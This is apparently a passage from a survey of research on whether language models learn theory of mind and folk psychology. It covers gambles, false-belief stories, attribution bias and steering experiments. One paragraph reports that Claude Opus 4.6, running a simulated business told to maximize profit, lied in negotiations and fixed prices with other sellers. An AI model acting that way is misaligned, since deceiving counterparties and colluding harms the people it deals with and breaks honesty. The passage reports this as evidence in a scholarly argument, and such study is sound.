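Tiehen adds a premise from theory-theory, that a theory of mind is a theory about causes. If language models can't learn about causes, they can't have a theory of mind. He says they still answer correctly because the words for mental states appear in text, even though the states themselves are hidden. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as available to a model as the word "crying". The model can learn how such words go together without inferring anything unobserved.

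The weakest part of this argument is its description of text as mere correlation. Laboratory reports, recipes and repair forums record what people did and what happened as a result, so they contain evidence about interventions. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed in 2023 that a system can learn from such evidence without intervening itself. They trained agents only to imitate an expert who ran experiments to find out what caused what. When the agents could act for themselves, they used experiments to work out causal relations that had not appeared in their training.

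The ToMnet partly answers the point about words, because it had no mental vocabulary to learn from, yet its predictions depended on what each agent could have seen. Tiehen could reply that the ToMnet also learned only correlations, in this case between positions and movements. That reply is harder to defend for language models in which researchers have found components that track characters' beliefs. Even in those models, though, a representation that causes the model's answer may not represent beliefs as causes of what the characters do.

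Tiehen also proposes a test. A model with a theory of mind should use it on the people it talks to, by lying, pleading or making threats to get what it wants, and he finds little evidence of this. But Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 lied in negotiations and fixed prices with other sellers when it ran a simulated business with instructions to maximize profit. The model may have been writing the part of an unscrupulous trader, a familiar character in its training text, but it still showed the kind of behavior Tiehen proposed as a test.

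Writers also state causes directly, as with the "because" in the sentence about Joanna. Pearl's argument requires a source of causal assumptions, and human writers supply millions of them. Tiehen would say that a model learns only how the word "because" is distributed. But if the model can use what it learned to predict the effects of actions that nobody has described, it is hard to say what else it would need to count as having learned about causes. This reply to Tiehen supports the inheritance explanation at least as much as the machinery explanation, since a model that learned about causes this way got its ideas of why people act from human writers.

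## Whether models share people's mistaken assumptions about people

A model could learn the same thing from people's explanations of each other as from their behavior, unless those explanations are wrong. Suppose managers everywhere write that staff resign over pay, but the records show that pay makes little difference. A model that learned from what managers write would predict that a raise keeps people from leaving, unlike a model that learned from the records.

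A proper test needs to measure both what people do and what other people expect them to do in the same situation. A model whose answers match the expectations seems to have learned from people's explanations, although human-like machinery could lead it to make the same mistakes. Most of the research concerns the assumption that people choose rationally. In Sam's case, this would mean assuming that his *b* is high.

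### Predicting which gamble people take

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200 pounds, so anyone who wanted the most money on average would gamble. According to *The Role of Time in Making Risky Decisions* (2015), 80% of people took the certain 3,000.

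People who chose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 weren't necessarily making a mistake. If someone values money at the square root of its amount, the gamble is worth 0.8 × √4,000 ≈ 50.6 to them and the certain sum √3,000 ≈ 54.8, so the certain sum is the rational choice. Studies that equate rationality with maximizing expected value use a narrow definition of it.

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices between gambles. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The gambles came from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems. At least 15 people answered each problem five times. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems that stated the probabilities and gave participants feedback. They tested the models both with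 and without a prompt to think step by step before answering.

| Model | Correlation with expected-value choice: direct answer | Step by step | Correlation with people's choices: direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.76 | not tested | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
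| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it predicted that people would almost always choose the gamble with the higher expected value. Real people do so much less reliably, and their choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with choosing the higher expected value.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 is somewhat smaller than it looks, because GPT-4o named one gamble for each problem, whereas the human figure uses the share of answers that favored each gamble. Even if most people chose the better gamble in every problem, by majorities spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the human correlation would be only about 0.87. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what share of people would choose each gamble, its answers had a correlation of 0.85 with expected-value choice, still far above the human figure.

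Participants' carelessness may explain part of the rest. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* examines the problems in choices13k where one gamble was plainly better than the other. People's answers were consistently closer to an even split than they should have been, perhaps because participants often chose more or less at random. A model that correctly predicted attentive people's choices would not predict this pattern.

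Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict a monkey's choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions for the monkey had a correlation of 0.87 with expected-value choice, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for its predictions about men and women of various ages. The monkey predictions also correlated better with real people's choices (0.63) than the predictions about people did (0.53 to 0.55). So GPT-4o assumed the monkey was less rational than people, but it overestimated how rational people are. It would be very unusual for a monkey to follow expected value as closely as GPT-4o predicted, which suggests that something besides a view of the chooser pushed the predictions toward expected value.

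### Inferring what people like

The second experiment ran in the other direction, from choices to wants. It used a 2017 study by Alan Jern and two colleagues, who showed people 47 choices between bags of candy and asked how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Someone who takes a bag with one black candy and leaves a bag with four other candies probably likes black candies a lot, but taking the only bag on offer reveals nothing. People's rankings of the 47 choices correlated at 0.98 with those of an inverse-planning formula, which treats the chooser as roughly rational.

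Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 pairs of choices, then turned the results into rankings. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and about 0.95 with the formula's. The correlation with people's ranking was only 0.65 when it answered directly.

Another version replaced the candies with electric shocks. When someone takes one shock over two, we learn little about which shock they mind least, and people's rankings followed the rational formulas less closely than with candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's, but at most 0.74 with any of the formulas. GPT-4o tended to depart from the rational answer where people did. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may use some of the same shortcuts as people. The shock result is better evidence of resemblance than the candy result, because people and models could agree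 about candy by both working out the sensible answer. In belief tests, the verb "thinks" produces another bias that people and models share.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models share people's expectation that others will act rationally. This is plausible, but testing it requires comparing people's judgments about others with the facts, and neither experiment has data on both. The gamble data include people's choices but not other people's predictions of them. For the candies, the researchers knew what people inferred about the choosers' preferences, but not what the choosers actually liked.

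They acknowledge the first gap and partly fill it with a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich. In that study, people who avoided or sought risks mistakenly predicted that others would do the same to a lesser degree. Their predictions were wrong in the same direction as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may still have exaggerated the mistake, since its reasoned predictions barely allowed for attitudes to risk.

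### Where the extra rationality comes from

The prompt itself included an assumption about the person's motive, that they were choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". A model that followed this literally would compare expected values. But the prompts for direct answers contained the same sentence, and no model's direct answers matched expected-value choice more closely than people's choices did.

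That comparison makes step-by-step reasoning the most likely cause. A model told to reason about two gambles will naturally multiply payoffs by probabilities, and once it has written down 3,200 and 3,000, the larger number is the obvious answer. Its prediction may then reflect a habit of calculating more than any view of people. Dana's colleagues might do the same if someone gave them a calculator and asked which gamble she would take.

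The direct answers didn't describe people accurately either. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers. In the best-fitting theory, the model usually weighed probabilities correctly but sometimes ignored them, as if every outcome were equally likely. The same theory also fits people best, but where the model ignored probabilities, people distort them in a characteristic way.

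Reasoning sometimes makes models' answers both more rational and more like people's. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), models without built-in reasoning estimated the expected payoffs of 121 games. Their estimates were closer to both the rational answers and people's when they wrote out their steps first.

Liu and colleagues propose a different source, the training text. Editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles, so a model might learn that people are more sensible than they are. If so, the model would have inherited a distorted record of behavior rather than a theory that anyone stated. But that distortion should also affect direct answers, and those did not overstate people's rationality. Editors also correct a writer's reasoning but not the characters' bad decisions, and text is full of people who bet badly.

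The remaining possible explanation is post-training, in which raters and automatic graders reward correct answers. This could teach a model to give the rational answer even when asked what a person would do. Liu and colleagues didn't compare models before and after post-training, so their results can't show whether this happened.

### Human-like preferences, rational beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, provide some evidence against a general push toward rationality. They asked 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk. The other ten concern beliefs, which in economics include estimates of probabilities and quantities.

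In the first part of one preference question, someone has received $1,000 and must choose between a certain gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining another $1,000. In the second part, they have received $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final sums are the same in both parts, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

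| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models showed both patterns less strongly. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave correct answers to only two belief questions. The newer models became more rational only on the belief questions, whereas they should have become more rational on both kinds if post-training simply rewarded rational answers. Bini and colleagues conjecture, without testing either idea, that human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help them find the right answers about probability.

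Models may also have read the answers to well-known questions. Results were similar on two newer tasks, forecasting a series of numbers and investing in stocks after seeing price charts, so memorized answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These questions asked the models for their own choices, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly asked for predictions about people. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose for itself, the choices it made after reasoning correlated at 0.93 with expected-value choices, which seems to conflict with the human-like preferences that Bini and colleagues found. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Liu and colleagues told the model to maximize dollars, while the question about $1,000 and $2,000 included no goal. When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors, the answers became only modestly more rational.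 Since a stated goal can shift the answers, part of the 0.94 for predictions about people may also come from the prompt.

### A guessing game

Models often lose strategic games because they expect people to reason more logically than people actually do, according to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. The claim comes from *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025).

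In the game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) sets out the usual levels of reasoning. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so a player should pick 33. If the others also pick 33, the player should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, but most people stop after one or two steps.

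Alekseenko and colleagues described groups of human players from earlier experiments to five models and asked each model 50 times to choose a number. The table shows the average guesses in four games with 18 players. The target was two-thirds of the average in three of the games and half the average in the other. The third column is the human average multiplied by the game's fraction, which is roughly the number that would have won.

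| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (half) | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

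The models guessed lower than people in 18 of the 20 comparisons. This shows that they played in a more sophisticated way than people, but not that they overestimated people. A player who expects an average of 36.7 should guess 24.5, and GPT-4o's guess of 22.0 is much closer to that than the typical undergraduate's. Eleven of the models' 20 guesses were below the winning number and nine were above it. Only Llama 4 Maverick consistently played as if people were more logical than they are.

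Alekseenko and colleagues' narrower claim, that models tend to treat opponents as more sophisticated than human players do, is easier to defend. The undergraduates' average guess was 36.7, but a player who guesses 36.7 to win must expect an average of about 55. People in this game seem to underestimate each other, and most of the models did not make that mistake. Even this reading is uncertain, because the prompt also described the model as belonging to the same group as its opponents and having the same skills. Its guess therefore reflects both how it expects them to play and how it portrays one of them.

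A smaller result comes closer to the error the test looks for. In an experiment with human players, anger led to higher guesses, a sign of shallower reasoning, but sadness made no reliable difference. All five models guessed higher when the prompt described angry players rather than calm ones. Four also guessed higher for sad players. Claude Sonnet 4's average, for example, rose from 9.8 to 15.3. The models may have inherited a common belief that any strong feeling clouds judgment. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask people how they expect sad players to do.

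### Blaming the person or the situation

When people explain what someone else did, they tend to give too much weight to character and too little to circumstances. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test of models for a version of this error. The model reads about a controversial action, either as the person who did it or as an onlooker, and rates explanations based on character and on circumstances. The bias is greatest if the model attributes the action to circumstances when it is the person who acted and to character when it is the onlooker.

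Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, used a similar design to study failures by AI agents. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failures that could be blamed on the agent or on outside causes, such as a vague request. Six models judged each record twice, once as the agent reviewing its own work and once as an outside auditor.

In the 100 records where one agent worked for another, the models blamed circumstances when in the agent's role but blamed the agent when in the auditor's role in 23–31% of cases. They did the reverse in 3–10%. Where the agent worked for a person, these figures were 5–29% and 1–4%. GPT-5.1 had the lowest rate of the first pattern, 5%, because it blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time.

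Li and colleagues attribute the bias to the human text that models learn from. A simpler explanation is that the models were playing their roles well, since an auditor's job is to find fault. When the record fits both answers, no one can say which is wrong. In a further test, the researchers knew whether the agent had lacked information or had reasoned badly. On financial questions, three models playing opposing roles identified the cause correctly only 43–55% of the time and changed their answer with the role in 18–53% of cases. Whenever the answer changed, at least one of the two had to be wrong, though these were mistakes about software rather than people.

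The evidence about people is less consistent. *Talent or Luck* (2025) found that when explaining people's successes and failures, larger models preferred internal causes such as effort and ability, while smaller ones preferred external causes such as luck. It is unclear why the smaller models would do this if models had simply absorbed the human tendency to favor internal causes from text.

MoCa (2023), an earlier project by Allen Nie and colleagues, showed that overall agreement can mislead. The researchers compared models' causal and moral judgments with people's on stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Newer models agreed with people more often, but they weighted factors such as whether the harm was avoidable quite differently from people.

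### Harm that nobody aimed at

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people's judgments of intention depend partly on whether the outcome is good or bad. In both versions of his story, the chairman of a company approves a plan knowing how it will affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% of people said that he harmed the environment intentionally when the plan was harmful, but only 23% said that he helped it intentionally when the plan was beneficial. The difference may be an error or may only show how people use the word "intentionally", but either way it is a feature of folk psychology that a model could pick up.

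*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reports an early attempt to reproduce the study with GPT-3.5. The model gave the chairman the maximum blame for the harm in every run and the maximum praise for the benefit in 99.2% of runs. The answers varied so little that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared three open models before and after post-training to find out why models judge bad side effects as more intentional than good ones. The models read 80 stories and rated how intentional each side effect was from 0 to 10. The ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped before post-training, but afterward all three models rated the bad ones as clearly more intentional.

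This suggests that the models learned the bias in post-training, from examples or human feedback, rather than from novels and court reports. But a pretrained model that is bad at using a rating scale would also show little difference, whatever it had learned about intentions. The same doubt applies to Armstrong's questions, which the purely pretrained version of GPT-3 answered badly.

Raimondi and colleagues also replaced the post-trained model's internal activity at one layer with the pretrained model's. At a critical layer, this was enough to remove the effect. They conclude that the bias is located in a specific set of layers. But the activity at a layer depends on all the layers before it, so the swap also removes the effects of changes post-training made earlier in the model. The result confirms that post-training made the difference, but it doesn't show whether post-training taught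 the model a new bias or brought out one it already had.

### Training on real choices

Researchers can also correct a model's assumptions about people by training it further on their choices. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between gambles. Liu and colleagues report that the model then predicted human choices about as well as simple machine-learning models built from the same data. A language model can therefore learn not to overestimate people's rationality. Ordinary training text probably contains far more advice on how to choose between gambles than records of what people chose, and further training on those records changes the balance.

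This result fits the inheritance explanation fairly well. It counts against a version of the machinery explanation based on simulation theory, in which a model acquires something like human decision-making by predicting text. Such a model could apply that decision-making to the two gambles and would lean toward the certain 3,000 without seeing any records. The result is less of a problem for the machinery explanation if people understand one another through a theory, because they also seem to overestimate how rational others are, and a model with the same theory would make the same mistake.

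Better prediction of people's choices doesn't show that the model has identified what they want, and that difference matters for value learning. Someone who takes the certain 3,000 may do so because they dread losing or because they need exactly that sum for rent. The same limit applies to the network that Shah and colleagues trained without known rewards.

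## What belief tests show about word statistics and consistent reasoning

Models can learn both right answers and human errors from patterns in wording, without reasoning. In stories like Maxi's, someone who leaves the room usually comes back and looks in the wrong place, so a model could learn to name the object's old location whenever a character goes out. Researchers have tried to measure how much of models' performance such patterns explain by writing stories in which the patterns don't help. They have also checked whether a model's answers about beliefs, wants and actions are consistent with each other.

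### Predicting people's answers from a model's

Trott and colleagues wrote 192 passages to test GPT-3, all versions of 12 scenarios. In one scenario, Sean puts his book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean either watches her or is out of the room. The passage ends with one of two unfinished sentences, "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every passage mentions each container twice, and the researchers varied which one comes first and which comes last. A model that always named the container mentioned first, the one mentioned last or the more common word would be right half the time.

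They scored a model by its log odds, ln *p*(box) − ln *p*(basket). If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.3 and "basket" a probability of 0.1, the log odds are about 1.1. A score above zero means the model favors "box", which is correct if Sean was away and wrong if he watched.

In 2026 Trott and colleagues repeated the test on 41 open models from five families released between 2023 and 2025: Pythia, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. The log odds of 14 models shifted reliably depending on whether Sean saw the move, always in the right direction. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, were right 74.5% of the time, the same score as the 2022 version of GPT-3 in the first study. The average was 56.4%. Models with ten times as many parameters were about 8 percentage points more accurate.

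People's score of 82.7% in the first study excludes those who wrongly answered a check question about where the object was at the start or end of the story. With everyone included, the score falls to 55.8%. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither container, so most of the people who gave them probably hadn't read the story properly. The higher score is therefore a better estimate of how attentive readers perform. GPT-3 also made mistakes on the check questions, answering both correctly for 86% of the passages.

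Trott and colleagues tested whether models respond to the same things as people but more weakly, which a gap in accuracy can't show. They used a regression, a formula that predicted whether each person would say "box" from a model's log odds, the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the containers appeared. Then they added whether Sean had seen the move. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, which it would not have done if the log odds already reflected the full effect of Sean's absence on people's answers.

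This test is more lenient than it sounds because a regression can multiply the log odds by any number. A model could pass even if it reacted to Sean's absence a tenth as strongly as people do, as long as it reacted as consistently. The models failed because their reactions varied between passages in ways that people's did not. The best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation between passages in people's answers.

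Still, text may contain enough information to explain the whole human effect. Larger models predicted people's answers better, and the study left out the leading commercial models because their developers disclose too little about training. The results from the 41 models are therefore a lower limit on what a system can learn about beliefs from text. If a stronger model passed, we would not know whether it relied on shallow associations, because its log odds would reflect whatever it had computed, including any representation of what Sean saw.

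### How "thinks" changes the answer

People and models respond much more similarly to the wording of the last sentence than to Sean's absence. Both choose the old location more often after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the". In the 2026 study, this wording effect was larger in people than in about 49% of the models, while Sean's absence affected people more than it affected any of the models.

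Trott and colleagues suggest that models can learn the effect of "thinks" from ordinary usage. A speaker who is sure the book is in the basket will normally say Sean "knows" it is there. If she says he "thinks" so, she hints that he may be wrong. A model that has often read "thinks" before doubtful or false claims can learn that the word carries this hint. No particular word marks what Sean saw, so a reader has to keep track of who was in the room when the book moved.

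The hint can be strong enough to override the story. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models on the same passages, including OLMo 2 models. A search of the OLMo 2 training data found none of the passages. The table shows how often each OLMo 2 model (2024–25) chose the old location at the end of pretraining, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

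| Parameters | "goes to get", owner away | "goes to get", owner watching | "thinks", owner away | "thinks", owner watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

A careful reader would choose the old location nearly always when the owner was away and almost never when he watched. When the prompt ended in "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose it in 94% of stories where the owner was away and 81% of stories where he watched. It would have done very well in a study that used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks", even though it usually chose the old location in both kinds of story.

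The difference between the two kinds of story is a better measure of whether a model uses what the owner saw. For the 13-billion model, the difference was 13 points after "thinks" and 44 points after "goes to get". In the "goes to get" stories, it rises with every step in model size, from 2 points to 58, so larger models use what the owner saw more than smaller ones do. They also lean toward the old location, which fits Kouwenhoven and colleagues' report that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones.

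Kouwenhoven and colleagues then intervened on the post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. They recorded its internal activity at the last word of passages from 11 scenarios and subtracted the activity for "goes to get" endings from the activity for "thinks" endings. They added the resulting "think" direction to the model's activity while it processed passages from the twelfth scenario, and repeated the procedure, holding out each scenario in turn. The effects were clearest in layers 10 to 12. Adding the direction to "goes to get" passages made the model more accurate when the owner was away and less accurate when he had watched. Subtracting it had the opposite effect.

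In one exception, adding the direction to "thinks" passages made the model less accurate when the owner was away, perhaps because the model was already scoring close to the maximum and the addition only disrupted it.

The intervention confirms that the wording can change the model's answer while the events of the story stay the same. But besides the hint of doubt, the two endings also differ in that one describes a belief and the other an action, and the direction captures both differences. Repeating the experiment with "knows" would help separate them. If "knows" pushed the model toward the new location, the hint of doubt would be the better explanation.

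### When the ability appears in training

Models learn about false beliefs much later than they learn grammar. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that OLMo 2 scored above 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but needed 250 times as much text (12.5%) to do better than chance on false beliefs.

Rivière and colleagues found that a model also has to be large enough to benefit from more training text. The Pythia models (2023), which had about a tenth as much training text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model also stayed at chance, despite its extra text. Only the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and by then they had processed much more language than a person meets in a lifetime. If people learn about beliefs partly from language, they must either learn from it far more efficiently than these models do or have other help.

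We would expect a model to learn a computation late if it depends on simpler abilities. The 13-billion-parameter model did learn to report where an object was at the beginning and end of a story before it learned to predict where the owner would look. However, it could say who had moved the object but not who had first put it away, even though it was best at tracking the beliefs of the character who had put it away.

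The model also made a mistake that is hard to reconcile with tracking beliefs. Rivière and colleagues changed the last sentence so that it was about the belief of Anna, who had moved the book herself and so knew where it was. When the sentence said "Anna thinks", the model favored the old location, and it did so more strongly if Sean had been out of the room. A child who worked out Maxi's belief from what Maxi saw would have no reason to think his mother was mistaken too. The model seems to have partly learned to connect a kind of story with an answer, rather than each character with what that character saw.

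The timing of the model's progress supports the same conclusion. Late in pretraining, its accuracy suddenly rose on "goes to get" stories in which the owner was away, and suddenly fell on "thinks" stories in which he had watched. A general shift toward answering with the old location would produce both changes.

### Removing explanations from the training text

Hu and colleagues suggested removing words such as "know" and "believe" from the training text, but nobody appears to have published that experiment. Kouwenhoven and colleagues would like to see a model trained without stories in the format of the false-belief task, which would show how much of the tendency to favor the old location comes from such stories.

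*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) aims to separate two kinds of evidence from which a model can learn the same grammatical restriction. A learner might avoid "explain me the problem" because people say "explain the problem to me" instead, or because it has met "explain" thousands of times and never in that pattern. Researchers could use a similar design to study motives, since a model could learn the same premise about them from explanations or from plain records of behavior. They could remove each kind of text from the training data in turn, and then both. They could test the account of "thinks" with less work by deleting only the sentences in which the word introduces a false claim and checking whether the lean toward the old location disappears.

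The nearest existing experiment concerns the beliefs a model expresses as its own, not those it attributes to other people. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) further trained ten open models, released between 2024 and 2026, on short replies to a counselor. GPT-4o (2024) had written the replies in the voices of people who held one of six beliefs, with about 343 replies for each belief. Software rejected any reply that named the belief or explained the speaker's thinking, but training on the remaining replies could still instil the beliefs.

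So models can infer a belief from reactions even when the new training data contain no explanations of it. But all ten models, as well as GPT-4o, had already been trained on many explanations of how people with such beliefs react. They may have recognized a pattern that was explained in their pretraining data. Ruling this out would require a model trained without those explanations.

### Two worlds with the same logic

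Someone who understands how beliefs and wants lead to actions can apply that understanding in unfamiliar settings, and can reason from wants to actions or from actions to wants. In November 2024, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues tested whether the May 2024 version of GPT-4o could do the same, and they reported the results in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026).

In the first of the two worlds, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs about the contents, which may be wrong, and he dislikes at most one of the fruits. In the second world, he is at a film festival in a country whose language he doesn't speak. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Each is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the box and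 the late film to the basket, so every situation in one world has an exact counterpart in the other.

GPT-4o predicted Jason's choice in all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents in each world. In both worlds, a formula that weighs beliefs, desires and costs fitted its predictions better than simpler formulas that omit some of them, though the fit was looser for the films. Judged on either task alone, GPT-4o seemed to reason about Jason much as people would.

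The researchers then checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. They also reversed the task, asking it to infer Jason's beliefs or desires from his actions.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's beliefs, from his desires and action | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| His action, from his beliefs and desires | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
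| His beliefs and desires together, from his action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| His desires, from his beliefs and action | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

A system that applied one theory to both worlds should show a correlation close to 1 in every row. The result for desires matters most because inferring desires is the closest of the four tasks to explaining a motive. Dana's colleagues do the same thing when they work out what she wants from what she did and a rough idea of what she believes. GPT-4o's correlation for desires is 0.18, so its answers about fruit account for only about 3% of the variation in its answers about films.

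The other correlations are harder to interpret. The prompts included the true contents of the containers and the true genres of the films, so GPT-4o could have reached much of its 0.78 correlation for beliefs by predicting that Jason was right. The correlation for actions may understate how consistent its predictions were. Under the full formula, Jason takes the nearer option in 85% of the combinations, and two sets of predictions with that same split could agree in 87% of cases but correlate at only 0.48. This comparison is rough because the study correlated GPT-4o's probabilities, not its final choices.

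Some of GPT-4o's weakness at inferring desires may come from the task. Jason's choice often reveals nothing about his tastes. If he opens the nearby box believing that it contains both fruits, he might like both or only one. GPT-4o then has to rely on an assumption about what people usually like (a prior over goals, in Baker and colleagues' model), and that assumption could reasonably differ between oranges and romance films. Even a consistent reasoner could therefore score below 1, though probably nowhere near as low as 0.18. Human answers in both worlds would show how much lower a score to expect, but the study compares GPT-4o with formulas instead of people.

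The final test checked only whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent with each other. Suppose Jason walks to the basket and GPT-4o infers that he dislikes apples. It should then predict that someone with that dislike and the same beliefs would walk to the basket. A model with any workable theory of how minds produce actions would pass, even if that theory were quite unlike a human's. GPT-4o often failed in both worlds. It also failed a stricter version, in which the researchers applied Bayes' rule to its predictions to calculate what it should have inferred.

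Muchovej and colleagues' results for GPT-4o fit a collection of associations tied to particular settings better than a single reusable computation. They go too far in concluding that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated, because answers can be related without fully agreeing. They expect other models to perform similarly, though they tested only this one.

### Altered false-belief stories

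Changing a small detail of a familiar story is another way to test whether a model depends on the setting. OpenAI's early models improved so quickly on standard stories that the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested theory of mind might have emerged in them. Jones, Trott and Bergen give his figures in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (2024). The original GPT-3 (2020) answered 40% of his false-belief questions correctly, two later versions from 2022 answered 70% and 90%, and GPT-4 (2023) answered 95%.

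Ullman then made eight simple changes to Kosinski's stories, such as making the bag of popcorn transparent, and the model that had scored 90% failed. He argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. This is reasonable if the average comes from many stories with the same structure, since a model can learn the structure without learning why it leads to the answer. In a larger 2023 study, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and found that small changes could make all of them give wrong answers.

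Jones and colleagues object that Ullman changed only a few items and didn't give his altered stories to people. Hu and colleagues noted that people also do worse on some altered stories. Even the attentive readers in Trott and colleagues' study got about one in six unaltered stories wrong, and the word "thinks" misled them too. Attributing Sean's ignorance to Anna is better evidence of a process unlike people's, because few attentive readers are likely to make that mistake, but Rivière and colleagues did not test people on that question.

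Newer models are less affected by changes to the stories or the wording of the questions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports this result for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, including GPT-5 and Grok 4 (both 2025). De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles because recent models may have been trained on his originals. The researchers think the models have become more reliable at finding the right answer and have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds, but the scores alone can't show whether this is correct.

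Kouwenhoven and colleagues found something close to the opposite in open models. Reasoning training made them worse at "goes to get" stories, both when the owner was away and when he had watched. The results probably disagree because Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of the next word, so the models could not write anything out first. Reasoning training may therefore improve what a model can work out in writing without improving the immediate judgment that people usually rely on when they read about Sean.

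### Stating a belief and using it

A model can also correctly report what someone believes but fail to use that information. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues created a test called SimpleToM to expose this gap. A similar gap appears in the results for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Whether the owner had seen the move changed its answers by 25 points when the sentence was about what he thinks, but by only 4 points when it was about where he goes. In the two larger models, the effect was greater for sentences about where he goes.

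Researchers can use games to test the two abilities separately. In Xie, Zhao and Wilson's *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), two players repeatedly choose between two actions. The seeker wins if their choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents are computer programs, some of which keep explicit estimates of what the other player will do, so the researchers know exactly what those programs "believe".

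GPT-5.4 (2026) was poor at working out these beliefs from records of earlier rounds. Its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, whereas guessing 50% every time would have been off by about 11. But when the researchers gave it the opponent's true beliefs, it chose the best available action 96% of the time, up from 67%. GPT-5.4 could use a belief much better than it could infer one, which is the reverse of the gap that SimpleToM was designed to expose. The comparison covers only 54 decisions in six matches, and the programs updated their beliefs by formulas that few people would follow.

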